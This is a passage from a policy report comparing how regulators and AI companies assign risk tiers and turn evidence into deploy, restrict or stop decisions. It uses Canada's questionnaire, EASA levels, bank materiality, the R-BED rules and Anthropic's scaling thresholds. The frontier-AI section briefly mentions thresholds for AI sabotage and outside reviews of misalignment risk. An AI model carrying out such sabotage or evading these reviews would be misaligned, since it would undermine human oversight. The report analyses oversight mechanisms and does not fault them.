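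The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly addresses this. Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they can't know everything, and again before the system goes into use, this time describing the system they built. They must also publish the results and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A stricter rule would assign the highest risk score to any question left unanswered at the second stage, which would give departments a reason to find the answer.

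### What is known about compliance in Canada

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reported that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the departments responsible for employment, transport and veterans' affairs had used the assessment process. Publishing the assessments lets outsiders read and question a department's answers, which they could not do with ALTAI's private charts.

Published assessments are weaker evidence that departments comply overall. A department that skips the questionnaire has nothing on the portal, so calculating a compliance rate requires a full list of the systems that should have an assessment. Departments also write the answers themselves. They should be ready to provide supporting documents, but readers see the answers whether or not anyone has checked those documents.

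The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, included periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's "challenges and risks". In November 2024 the secretariat changed the wording of departments' main duty from "completing and releasing" the assessment to "completing, approving and publishing" it, according to its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). A named official who has to approve the answers has more reason to question them, though approval within the same department is not an independent check.

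An earlier version of the tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and Kaye reported that its designers had also revised the scoring. It is reasonable to revise a new method, but doing so makes results harder to compare. If a system moved from Level II to Level III between versions, it might have become riskier, or only the questions might have changed.

### Aviation: the division of work between people and machines

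In European aviation, the tier starts from how much of the work the machine does. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct interaction with the user and no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
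| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

One use case in an EASA concept paper is a system that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot. By the description above, it would be Level 1 if the pilot chose whether to accept each suggestion, and Level 2 if the system changed the frequency itself while the pilot watched. A wrong frequency might do more harm at Level 2, because the pilot would have to notice a mistake that had already happened.

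The levels help authorities decide what to find out about people. For the Level 1 version, an authority would want to know how often pilots accept wrong suggestions. For the Level 2 version, it would also want to know whether pilots can notice a wrong action and reverse it in time, including when they are busy. EASA warns that users may trust a system too much or too little and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask, among other things, whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

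The division of work is a poor measure of danger, however. A Level 3 system that cleans an empty hangar may be much less dangerous than a Level 1 system that advises a pilot during landing. EASA therefore holds that the effort should also be in proportion to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. Its framework groups the evidence into four themes:

- **AI assurance:** evidence that the system works safely within its declared operating conditions, including tests of robustness, checks on the data, and a link to the aircraft's or service's safety assessment.
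- **Transparency and explainability:** what users and authorities need to know about the system's purpose, limits and outputs.
- **Human oversight:** training, alerts, and ways for people to override the system and recover from its errors.
- **Ethics and societal acceptance:** fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence.

EASA's concept paper also adapts ALTAI's broad list of questions for a narrower scheme in aviation. Within that scheme, the authority can connect the answers to a particular function, a declared set of operating conditions and an existing safety assessment.

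For AI tools used by approved aviation organisations, EASA adds a rule that resembles the FDA's idea of influence. A tool might not need qualification, a formal check that it is fit for the job, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such verification in work that affects safety, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Full verification is a stricter requirement than in the FDA's vial example, where measuring a sample was enough to make the model's influence low.

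The legal side is less settled. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should provide a framework that other parts of aviation can adopt later. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would build this generic framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

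EASA had apparently not published the second proposal by early September 2026. Its conference paper from that month describes NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and lists recent work without mentioning a successor. The second proposal is supposed to connect the general specifications to the approvals that companies apply for. Without it, a maker of inspection software can see what kinds of evidence EASA wants, but not exactly how they will fit into the maintenance rules.

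EASA has been extending its guidance to systems that need less human involvement. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft covers Level 3 and additional techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. In some Level 3 operations no human user would be present, so a company could no longer rely on a human operator to make up for weak evidence about the system.

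### Banking: materiality

In 2011, long before the current interest in AI, the Federal Reserve and another federal regulator told US banks to validate their models, with a rigour that depended partly on each model's materiality (roughly, how much it mattered to the bank). Under this guidance, known as SR 11-7, validation included having people independent of the developers examine a model's design and compare its outputs with what later happened.

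In April 2026, supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance that also scales effort to a model's materiality. A bank would therefore put more effort into validating a model that values most of its mortgages than into validating one that forecasts demand for cash at a few branches.

Materiality accounts for how much business depends on a model, which a rating based on a single decision can miss. A small pricing error is trivial on one loan but could threaten the bank's profits if repeated across 200,000. However, harm to the bank can be very different from harm to customers. If a model wrongly rejects 500 people a month for small emergency loans, the bank might lose almost nothing, while some of those people could miss a rent payment. Fair-lending and consumer protection laws address some of these harms, but an assessment based on materiality alone could give such a model a low rating.

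The 2026 guidance excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces content such as text. There is a reasonable technical case for treating them separately, because a bank can check a predicted default rate against the actual rate, but it has no equally simple check for an assistant that writes a different summary each time or chooses its own sequence of steps.

The exclusion still creates an odd boundary. A simple statistical model that helps set overdraft limits would fall under the guidance, while an AI assistant that reads loan applications and recommends refusals might not, even though the assistant could easily matter more to the bank and its customers. If the assistant is excluded, the guidance offers no tier for it, and the bank has to decide for itself how much evidence to collect. The exclusion does not make the assistant low-risk, since banks have a general duty to operate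 safely whatever technology they use.

### The same system in different tiers

All four schemes respond to something important, but each can be lowered in a different way.

| Scheme | What mainly sets the tier | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision | Adding other evidence to the decision |
| Canada | Points on a questionnaire | Lower-scoring answers about risk, or at least 80% of the mitigation points |
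| EASA | The division of work between people and machines, alongside safety risk | Giving people more of the work |
| US bank supervisors | Materiality | Relying on the model for less of the bank's business |

Under the FDA's approach, the same benefits agency model could have moderate or high influence, depending on the question chosen in the first step. If the question is which claims are irregular, the model's influence is moderate, because caseworkers provide other evidence about every flagged claim. If the question is who should face a review, its influence is high, because the model's output alone determines the answer.

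The system would fall under more than one of EASA's levels. For the 384 flagged claims, the model supports a caseworker who makes the decision, as at Level 1. The agency pays the other 9,616 without anyone looking at them, which is closer to Level 2 or 3. Describing the system as "human in the loop" would therefore be accurate for fewer than 4% of claims.

A bank-style rating would depend on whose interests count. Needless reviews take some staff time, so the model might look immaterial to the agency's budget. But the same review could seriously harm a family by delaying its payment for weeks.

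Consequence is probably the best starting point, because it is the reason for having tiers. Influence and autonomy then help show how likely a person or another source of evidence is to catch the system's mistakes. A questionnaire is the easiest method to apply consistently across hundreds of systems, but its designers have to choose how to weight the answers, and the total score can hide a severe consequence. A regulator could keep the questionnaire and add a rule that certain answers, such as a risk of losing essential income, automatically put a system in a high tier.

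### When a system is in the wrong tier

Placing a system in too low a tier is likely to go uncorrected for longer than placing it in too high a tier, because the organisation saves money and nobody collects the evidence that might reveal the mistake. An organisation whose system is placed too high has reason to complain, since it must pay for unnecessary evidence.

The organisation that wants to use the system usually makes the first assessment, so its interests can affect the tier. Even honest assessors may disagree, as they did when using ALTAI. Answers to Canada's questionnaire may vary somewhat too, since they also depend on what people know about a system and how they judge its effects.

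Regulators differ in how early an outsider sees the rating. The FDA offers to discuss a company's rating before the company carries out its plan. EASA recommends early, non-binding discussions between authorities and applicants, and suggests that authorities decide what documents, test evidence and audit access they need. In Canada, outsiders can challenge an assessment once it is published, but they may be able to challenge a final assessment only when the system is ready for use.

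The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review for projects at Level II or higher, so a department that wrongly scores its system as Level I avoids the review most likely to discover the error. Reviewing a random sample of Level I systems would catch some of these errors at modest cost and show how often departments get the level wrong.

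### Cliffs between tiers

Any scheme with sharp boundaries will treat some nearly identical systems very differently. In the Canadian example, the agency's 62nd mitigation point moved the system a whole level, but a 63rd would not move it further. An agency just below the boundary has a strong incentive to claim one more safeguard and little incentive to check that it works.

The FDA's matrix has no numerical boundaries, so companies can't aim for a particular score. But they also can't easily predict their rating, and two reviewers could rate the same model differently. Early discussion with the FDA reduces this problem for companies that seek it, but it takes staff time that would be harder to spare if the number of AI submissions kept growing.

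Regulators could keep using scores but make the jump in requirements between tiers less abrupt. For instance, an independent reviewer could examine any system that scores within five percentage points of a boundary and decide whether the higher tier's main requirements should apply. Some assessments would still reach the wrong result, but a single doubtful answer would be less likely to determine the outcome.

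### Small harms and many users

Tiers can also fail when a system makes many decisions that each seem minor. The benefits agency's model causes 192 needless reviews a month. At the same rate, a national agency with a million claims a month would have 19,200. If each review delayed a payment by two days, claimants would together wait an extra 38,400 days every month, but an assessor who considered only one claimant might call the consequence low.

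The FDA's definition of consequence covers the severity and probability of harm, but does not explicitly include the number of people affected. Canada's guidance addresses scale more directly by suggesting that departments review their assessments more often when a system handles many cases or affects many clients. More frequent reviews could reveal a problem sooner, but would not by themselves move the system to a higher level. Materiality comes closest to including scale in the tier itself, if it also counts losses to people outside the organisation.

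Scale is harder to see when many organisations use the same product. If fifty towns buy one model for checking housing applications, each may correctly report that it handles only a few hundred cases, but a fault in the model would affect all fifty. A regulator that receives a separate assessment from each town needs to record which supplier and version the town uses, or it will underestimate the combined risk.

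### Systems outside every tier

Some systems receive no tier because they fall outside a scheme's scope. The FDA's draft excludes AI for drug discovery and for operational tasks that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. Baser points out that this excludes most of the AI projects drug companies have publicly announced.

The exclusions are reasonable. A company can use AI to search for promising molecules without endangering anyone, since it must still test the resulting drug. But the former FDA official in Eglovitch's 2025 report described "significant gray areas" in clinical trial operations and manufacturing, where a company might not include its use of AI in a submission but FDA inspectors could still examine it. The official wanted more guidance on these cases.

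A scheme also can't assign a tier to a system that nobody discloses. Baser reviewed 1,391 documents from the records of bodies that advise health systems on which treatments are worth paying for, and found that only 3 disclosed any use of AI. In surveys, between 25% and 81% of people in the field reported using it. The figures are not directly comparable, because someone who uses AI to tidy a paragraph may count as a user in a survey without having anything important to disclose. Even so, the gap is large enough that a regulator should not treat a lack of disclosure as evidence that a submission involved no AI.

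Baser criticizes current disclosure forms for focusing on whether AI wrote the text, and argues that reviewers need to know whether it selected the evidence, chose which patients to include, derived the outcome measure or wrote the analysis code, and whether the recommendation would change without it. The last question is close to the FDA's idea of influence. A regulator could ask every applicant this question before assigning a tier, including those who believe their system is out of scope.

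## How can evidence lead to a decision to deploy, restrict or stop a system?

After the benefits agency collects the evidence required for its model's tier, someone still has to decide whether to keep using the model. The test results alone won't settle this, because officials could reasonably disagree about whether the model's 80% detection rate outweighs its unequal rates of wrongful flags for Groups A and B.

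The agency needs a rule for turning results into a decision. The rule should set out who decides, which outcomes are possible, how to handle missing evidence, how long an approval lasts and what would reopen it. *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* (Khashu, 2026) argues that hospitals should govern decisions rather than models, and that someone must have the authority to modify, suspend or retire a system. The paper is conceptual and does not explain how much evidence each outcome should require.

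*R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026) writes out such rules. It is one independent researcher's specification, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions. But the rules are definite enough for the benefits agency to apply, which also makes their weaknesses easier to find.

### Claims, evidence and controls

R-BED applies to a configured system, not to a model alone. It sorts the evidence into thirteen dimensions in three groups:

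- **Technical failure (six dimensions):** data, system design, whether the outputs meet a stated standard, fairness, where and for whom the system fails, and explainability.
- **Deployment controls (four):** limits on what the AI can do, people's ability to intervene, limits on how far a failure can spread, and detection of harm.
- **Consequences (three):** the extra harm in each affected case, the number of cases, and the legal and reputational effects.

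The dimensions have no scores or weights, so strong evidence about the data can't make up for a missing control. There is also no total for an official to act on. The decision depends on the status of individual claims, and each claim has one of four:

- **Supported:** the evidence is adequate, but only for the versions, people, conditions and period that it covers.
- **Refuted:** the evidence shows a violation.
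- **Unresolved:** important evidence is missing or too weak.
- **Not applicable:** someone has documented why the claim is irrelevant.

If a claim is about a rate, the organisation has to set the maximum acceptable rate before testing, and the claim is Supported only if the upper end of the confidence interval is within that maximum. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers try 25 times to force through a refund above the limit, and all 25 attempts fail. The upper end of the interval is still 13.7%, above the maximum of 10%, so the claim that the system blocks such refunds is Unresolved. After the company adds a new control, all 60 new attempts fail, which lowers the upper end to 6%, and the claim is Supported.

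One further scale describes who produced the evidence, and another describes how much is known about each control. Both have four levels, but they are independent of each other.

| Who produced the evidence | What is known about a control |
|---|---|
| I0: the team that builds or runs the system | L0: it exists |
| I1: another team under the same management | L1: someone has reviewed its design |
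| I2: an independent part of the organisation | L2: it met its targets in tests |
| I3: an outsider with no commercial stake in the result | L3: an I2 or I3 party has verified those tests |

An organisation can count human review as a control only after it has planted errors in the reviewers' normal workload and measured how many they catch. The benefits agency's caseworkers look at all 384 flagged claims a month, but the agency could not cite their reviews as a safeguard until someone had mixed in claims with known answers and checked the caseworkers' verdicts against those answers.

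### Five outcomes and eight rules

R-BED allows five decisions, which Srivastava calls dispositions:

- **Deploy:** use the system within stated limits.
- **Restrict:** use it only under specific conditions while the evidence is incomplete.
- **Escalate:** refer the decision to a higher authority, and meanwhile do nothing beyond what someone has already authorised.
- **Remediate:** do not extend its use until someone has fixed the problem and retested it independently.
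- **Stop:** suspend or retire it.

Eight rules limit when an organisation may choose Deploy or Restrict. They are stricter for a "high-consequence" harm, meaning one that is severe or irreversible. A control can reduce the chance of such a harm but does not change its classification.

Suppose the agency classifies loss of income as high-consequence, because a family that can't pay its rent may lose its home. The agency claims that Group B's rate of wrongful flags is at most 1.25 times Group A's. This claim is Refuted, since the ratio is 2.04 and even the lower end of its confidence interval is about 1.5. The agency also claims that payments continue until a caseworker has reviewed the flag. Nobody has tested this, so it is Unresolved.

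| Rule | Condition | The agency's position (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named person has authorised the system, with an expiry date | An official approved the model two years ago with no end date |
| 2 | The authorisation lists what would invalidate it and how staff would notice | Staff track unequal flags but not stopped payments |
| 3 | For Deploy, there is no refuted claim that matters to the decision, and no absolute prohibition that is refuted or unresolved; thresholds come before tests | The unequal flags rule out Deploy |
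| 4 | For Deploy, no claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved | The untested claim about payments also rules out Deploy |
| 5 | Restrict has a defined scope, size, duration and population; if a claim about a high-consequence harm is refuted or unresolved, a tested control outside the model prevents that harm | Using the model for only 5% of claims would not be enough |
| 6 | Controls count only if there is evidence that they work | The agency can't yet rely on its payment software |
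| 7 | For high-consequence harms, some evidence comes from outside the team, and the approver is neither the evaluator nor the business owner | The head of quality can measure the model but not approve it |
| 8 | The remaining risk is an upper limit or an open admission that nobody can estimate it, never an unstated zero | The agency has no estimate and has not admitted this |

Neither Deploy nor Restrict is available, so the agency has to suspend the model or find someone senior enough to grant an exception. Exceptions need a reason, a named approver and an end date.

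Suppose the payment safeguard then passes an independent test. The agency still can't choose Deploy, because the flags are as unequal as before. It could choose Restrict and run the model for 90 days with the safeguard active while it looks for better information about Group B's claims. The rules permit this despite the unequal flags only because the agency classified the loss of income, but not the review itself, as high-consequence. Claimants might disagree with that classification.

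The best feature of these rules is that missing evidence counts against approval. Canada's questionnaire does the opposite, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question about risk chooses the lowest score. The rules also require an organisation to explain how a restriction would prevent harm. For example, a pilot on 5% of claims harms fewer people than full use, but it doesn't reduce the harm to each of them.

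The rules are much weaker on the choice of thresholds. In the refund example, a control counts as preventing unauthorised refunds even though up to 6% of forced attempts might succeed, because the company chose a maximum of 10% for its pilot. Srivastava says general release would need a far lower figure but does not give one. An organisation can also leave out a claim it expects to fail. Srivastava acknowledges that a system could satisfy all eight rules and still be unsafe if the tests were poor.

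Another objection is that the rules apply to the AI system and not to whatever it replaced. If the agency suspends its model, caseworkers may go back to choosing claims by instinct, with worse results that nobody measures. R-BED compares losses with a stated baseline, but a favourable comparison does not lift the ban on Deploy in rules 3 and 4. The agency would need an exception to keep a flawed model that was better than the alternative.

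### The expected loss, and what would justify a lower one

An official who has to choose between repairs also needs to know how much harm each would prevent. For harm that begins with a failure, Srivastava uses this formula:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity

In the agency's case, a failure is a wrongful flag, which happens to 192 of 10,000 claims, or 1.92%. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the payment stops before a caseworker reviews the flag, and that a stopped payment costs the family 400 euros in late fees and borrowing. The expected loss is:

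0.0192 × 0.25 × 400 = 1.92 euros per claim

That comes to 19,200 euros a month. (The figure 1.92 appears twice only because 25% of 400 happens to be 100.)

Now suppose the agency changes its software so that payments continue until a caseworker records a decision, and this cuts the 25% to 2%. The loss falls to about 0.15 euros per claim, or 1,536 euros a month. The model still flags the same people, so its error rates alone would not show the improvement.

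The agency can't use the 2% merely because the software's designers expect it. If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To bring that limit down to 2%, the agency needs 149 trials in which the payment continues every time. With one failure, it would need 236. (The refund example uses two-sided intervals, which are stricter and would require 183 trials without a failure.)

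To have a good chance of showing that a safeguard fails less than 2% of the time, the agency needs one whose true failure rate is much lower. A safeguard that fails 2% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 149 trials without a failure, while one that fails 0.2% of the time has a 74% chance.

The trials also have to resemble real use. If staff run all 149 on a quiet afternoon, they won't learn how the safeguard performs on bank holidays, during server failures or in the rush at the end of the month. Because the harm is high-consequence, the safeguard must reach at least L2. Srivastava expects L3, which would mean someone independent had verified the results.

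The 25% also needs evidence. Srivastava gives a hypothetical comparison in which harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a control and 1 of 80 with it, so the observed rate falls by 96%. But the evidence supports a fall of only 59% if the assessor compares the lowest plausible rate without the control to the highest plausible rate with it. If the agency could show only that smaller fall, it should estimate its monthly loss at about 7,900 euros instead of 1,536.

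Adding a second control may help less than expected. Suppose staff also look for stopped payments every week and miss 10% of them. If the two controls fail independently, both fail 0.2% of the time (2% × 10%). But if both rely on the same payment records, they may fail together, and the figure could be as high as 2%.

Even with good evidence for every number, the sum leaves out a lot:

- **Who bears the loss.** Before the change, the expected loss is 1.60 euros per claim in Group A and 3.20 euros in Group B.
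- **Changes in severity.** The safeguard may fail mostly in complicated cases that take months to put right. If those cost 1,000 euros each, the monthly loss is 3,840 euros.
- **Rare disasters.** If a faulty update wrongly flagged 5,000 legitimate claims and also disabled the safeguard, families could lose 2 million euros in a month. R-BED requires at least one scenario of this kind for every high-consequence harm.
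- **Harm without a failure.** A caseworker could misuse the flags to target someone, or the benefit rules themselves could be harsh. R-BED assesses misuse and intended behaviour separately.
- **The cost of the control.** The agency will also keep paying irregular claims until a caseworker reaches them.
- **Harm without a price.** Srivastava does not convert humiliation or a false accusation of fraud into euros, so neither appears in the sum.

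The calculation is therefore most useful for comparing repairs. It suggests that the agency should fix its payment software before spending a year trying to improve the model slightly, but it can't show that a loss of 1,536 euros a month is acceptable.

### When approval runs out

Evidence about last year's system may not apply to this year's. Under R-BED, each important piece of evidence has a review date and, if needed, an expiry date, and an authorisation can't last longer than the evidence it depends on.

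Changes can also end the life of evidence early. Staff list the components that each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model, the data or a control, and how strongly. The effect of a change then follows from a default table:

| Size of the change | If the evidence depends critically on the component | If the component is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Someone reviews the evidence | Nothing | Nothing |
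| Minor | Staff repeat the test | Someone reviews the evidence | Nothing |
| Major | The evidence becomes invalid | Staff repeat the test | Someone reviews the evidence |

If the supplier released a major new version of the agency's model, the old error rates would become invalid. The claims they supported would go back to Unresolved, and someone would have to review the authorisation. The test results for the payment safeguard could remain valid because it runs on separate software. It would therefore be sensible to repeat only the tests that the new version affects, which would spare the agency another 149 trials.

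However, the method relies on the agency's list of dependencies. If the new model sent its flags in a format that the payment software ignored, the safeguard could fail while its evidence still looked current. Twelve small monthly patches could also add up to a different model without requiring a retest. Srivastava says organisations should set their own limit on accumulated changes.

R-BED also sets how closely staff should watch a system after approval. It assigns each system to one of four monitoring tiers based on how severe the consequences are, how many people they affect, how well tested the controls are, whether the evidence is current, and whether staff would notice harm in time.

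| Monitoring tier | Check of signals | Human review | Retest of controls | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| T2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| T3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| T4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

The benefits model would start in T1, since the harm is serious and the safeguard is untested. With a verified safeguard, current evidence and fast detection, it could move to T2. It could not go lower, because losing a home may be irreversible. If every retest took 149 trials, moving to T2 would reduce the agency's trials from 1,788 a year to 596.

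These intervals are illustrative defaults and do not come from data. An organisation that can't afford checks at these intervals is supposed to report the unfunded ones to its governance committee instead of moving the system to a lower tier.

R-BED's default response to any completed harm of a high-consequence kind is Stop, pending a review, which would not suit the agency. With 192 needless reviews a month, a safeguard that failed 2% of the time would wrongly stop about four payments, with a 98% chance of at least one. The agency would have to suspend its model almost every month even though the safeguard was within its limit. Even a failure rate of 0.2% would trigger a suspension about one month in three. The agency could set a stricter limit or suspend the model only after several stopped payments, but in either case it has to choose the limit and the trigger together.

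### What would show that the rules work

Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for other researchers to test, and reports no results for any of them:

1. Trained reviewers agree on the status of claims, and on which harms are high-consequence, more often than chance would predict.
2. Reconstructing past incidents with R-BED reveals the gaps that investigators later reported, more often than an unstructured review does.
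3. Independent tests of controls find failures that self-assessment misses.
4. Estimates of a control's effectiveness predict how well it later contains failures.
5. Teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost, and doing so changes at least one decision or safeguard.
6. The rules block decisions that experts consider unsupported without blocking many that experts consider supported.
7. On a fixed budget, the monitoring tiers prevent more expected harm than monitoring everything equally or according to how often failures occur.

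The sixth matters most to a regulator. Rules that demand this much evidence will block some bad systems, but they may also block many good ones whose owners can't afford 149 trials. The first sets a low bar, because reviewers could agree more often than chance and still disagree in a third of cases. That would be too often if a single status could decide whether a system stays in use.

### Graded levels for robots

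R-BED leads to a decision about a system. Another approach grades how strong a claim the evidence can support. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey from Xspark AI and several universities in China, proposes six such levels for robots. They are also called T0 to T5, but are unrelated to R-BED's monitoring tiers.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim, even if the robot has performed well in demonstrations |
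| T1 | Predefined movements within physical limits, under constant supervision |
| T2 | Some autonomous skills, with a person ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task in validated conditions, including asking for help in time |
| T4 | Several tasks in a validated setting, with no need for immediate human help in foreseeable failures |
| T5 | A claim that people keep re-examining as the robot, its tasks and its surroundings change |

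An assessor considers five dimensions: capability, safety, the engineering of the whole system, the evidence, and governance during use. The robot's level can't be higher than its weakest safety-critical dimension allows, so a highly capable robot with poor monitoring might get no further than T1 or T2. A level applies to a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place. A warehouse robot could be at T3 for moving validated types of boxes, but that level would not carry over if it were given a new gripper or moved to a public street. The robot can lose its level if evidence expires, monitoring breaks down, an incident remains unresolved or the configuration changes.

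The levels make it easier to approve a system under some conditions but not others. For example, a factory inspector might allow a T2 robot only where a trained person can take over, but allow a T4 robot to work an unattended night shift. The survey does not offer the levels as a certification scheme, and it leaves numerical thresholds to standards for each field. Until those standards exist, two inspectors could reasonably place the same robot at T2 and T3. The levels also don't determine who may approve a robot, so they would have to be part of a larger decision rule.

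The survey also shows that stopping is not always safe. A robot that freezes while supporting a patient or carrying a heavy load may cause the injury the stop was meant to prevent. It may need to put the load down first, or hold still until someone arrives. Stopping software can cause a milder version of this problem. If the benefits agency switches off its model without a fallback, it will either pay every irregular claim or delay every payment. Anyone with the power to stop a system should therefore have a tested plan for what happens next.

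### Thresholds at frontier AI companies

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, face a harder version of the same decision because they must judge dangers that have not yet occurred. Anthropic published the first safety framework for this purpose in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The basic idea is to name a dangerous capability in advance and require stronger safeguards, or a halt, once a model has it.

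Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two cover AI that could help make chemical or biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The third covers AI with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research.

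Anthropic sets, judges and revises these thresholds itself:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Propose changes to the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying it out |
| Approve changes | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body |
| Assess the risks | Anthropic's own experts, in a report every three to six months |
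| Decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approve a decision that relies heavily on the risks from other companies' models | The board and the trust as well |
| Review the report from outside | At least one external reviewer, if a model has passed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information; the trust can also request a review |

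This arrangement would not satisfy R-BED's seventh rule, because the chief executive runs the business that benefits from a release. Under the policy, the board and the trust receive the reports and internal criticism, but usually after the decision.

Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than the basic idea suggests. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it can't promise to follow alone. It commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. In the other, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.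 Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. That is reasonable, but it makes the thresholds less useful to a regulator. If every developer's promise to stop depends on what its rivals do, they could all cross the same threshold without breaking their promises.

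### A threshold in practice

Events in 2026 show that it can be hard to tell when a company has crossed one of these thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, probably because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold, not 18-fold.

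Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. There may be good reasons for the change, but outsiders can't easily tell a clarification from a convenient adjustment when a company rewrites a threshold it is approaching.

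METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. It thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). If Anthropic had used R-BED's test, any realistic margin of error around 1.97 would have left the claim "below 2" Unresolved, and the company could not have treated it as safe.

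On 10 November, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. There is a good case for acting on expectations, since benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and said it was still "evaluating the implications".

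Twenty days later, Anthropic announced that it was holding back a new model for six weeks and limiting employees' use of it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It may extend the delay in January. Anthropic said it was delaying the release because its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests, were not good enough for a more capable model. This is evidence that a company will accept a costly delay on safety grounds, but weaker evidence that thresholds cause such delays, because Anthropic attributed this one to a judgement about safeguards rather than to the threshold it had just reported meeting.

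Outside reviewers could make these judgements more credible. They sometimes disagree with developers in public, as when METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research. Reviewers' freedom to explain their conclusions has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. As a result, readers could not check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

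Comparing models from different companies is even harder because each company defines its own thresholds. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists its thresholds for automated machine-learning research as not reached. This does not show that Argon is less capable of such research than Anthropic's models.

State laws now require some of this information to be public. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), reports that it will require annual independent audits from 2028. Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific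 definitions in separate compliance documents, so anyone checking its legal duties has to read those as well as the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its own promises, but the company still decides when to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies, and would limit the speed of development. CyberScoop reports that Amodei also suggested giving a federal centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted. The centre would need a legal right to see the companies' evidence, including the forecasts and internal measurements that METR could not publish.

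## What can be monitored once a system is in use?

After the system is approved, the benefits agency may receive different kinds of claims, its supplier may update the model, and its caseworkers may become less careful. Staff can notice these changes only if they keep measuring the system while people use it.

The NIST report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), examines what makes this monitoring difficult. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included federal staff, AI developers, organisations that use AI, outside evaluators and academics. The report sorts this material into six categories of monitoring.

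| Category | Question | What the benefits agency might watch (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of irregular claims that the model flags |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hours when the model is unavailable |
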